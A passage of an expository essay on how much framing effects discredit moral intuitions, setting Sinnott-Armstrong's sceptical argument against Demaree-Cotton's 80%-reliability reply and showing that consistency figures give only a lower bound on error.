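
### How much do framing effects discredit?

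A more sceptical position is that no weighting has any authority when framings conflict. Its best support comes from Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about moral intuitions, which are moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from others. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, the argument runs:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where these are unreliable, and ought to know it, the intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.
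2. Where framing affects an intuition, the intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing affects people's moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those situations, people need to confirm their moral intuitions by inference before they are justified in holding them.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but disputes the second, arguing that a framing effect makes an intuition unreliable only if it is likely enough to determine what the person believes. Demaree-Cotton estimated this likelihood from the difference in support between framings in a range of experiments. If 88% agree with a claim in one order and 66% in the other, about 22% of people would have answered differently. The average difference was about 20%, which leaves about 80% of judgments unchanged. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a belief to be justified,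 but Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability may be good enough, at least for a belief that remains open to challenge.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reject the 80% figure because it comes from comparing separate groups. They also argue that the acceptable error rate depends on the stakes, so a rate that is tolerable for judgments about an imaginary trolley may be too high for a judgment that could break up a family.

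The 80% figure measures consistency, not accuracy. Suppose 20% of people change a yes/no answer between two framings. Each of them is wrong under one framing, so if both framings are equally common, they alone produce an average error rate of 10%. The other 80% might all be right or all be wrong. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and framing experiments establish only the lower bound.

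Several influences may also act at once. Demaree-Cotton raises this as a possible objection and says there is not yet evidence to assess it. If three features of a text each had a 20% chance of determining someone's judgment, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the same people were susceptible to all three, it could be as low as 20%. In that case a researcher might do better to reduce the weight of those people's answers than the weight of any particular wording.

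Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion allows for justified moral beliefs, as long as something else confirms them. An averaged verdict can't provide that confirmation on its own, because inferring from it that an act is right requires a premise about how the framings mislead people. The students' answers fit two such premises equally well. If "saved" and "die" push the log-odds equally far in opposite directions, equal weights put the average on the correct side of one half, and it favours the gamble. If only "die" misleads people, all the weight belongs on "saved", and the average favours the sure programme.
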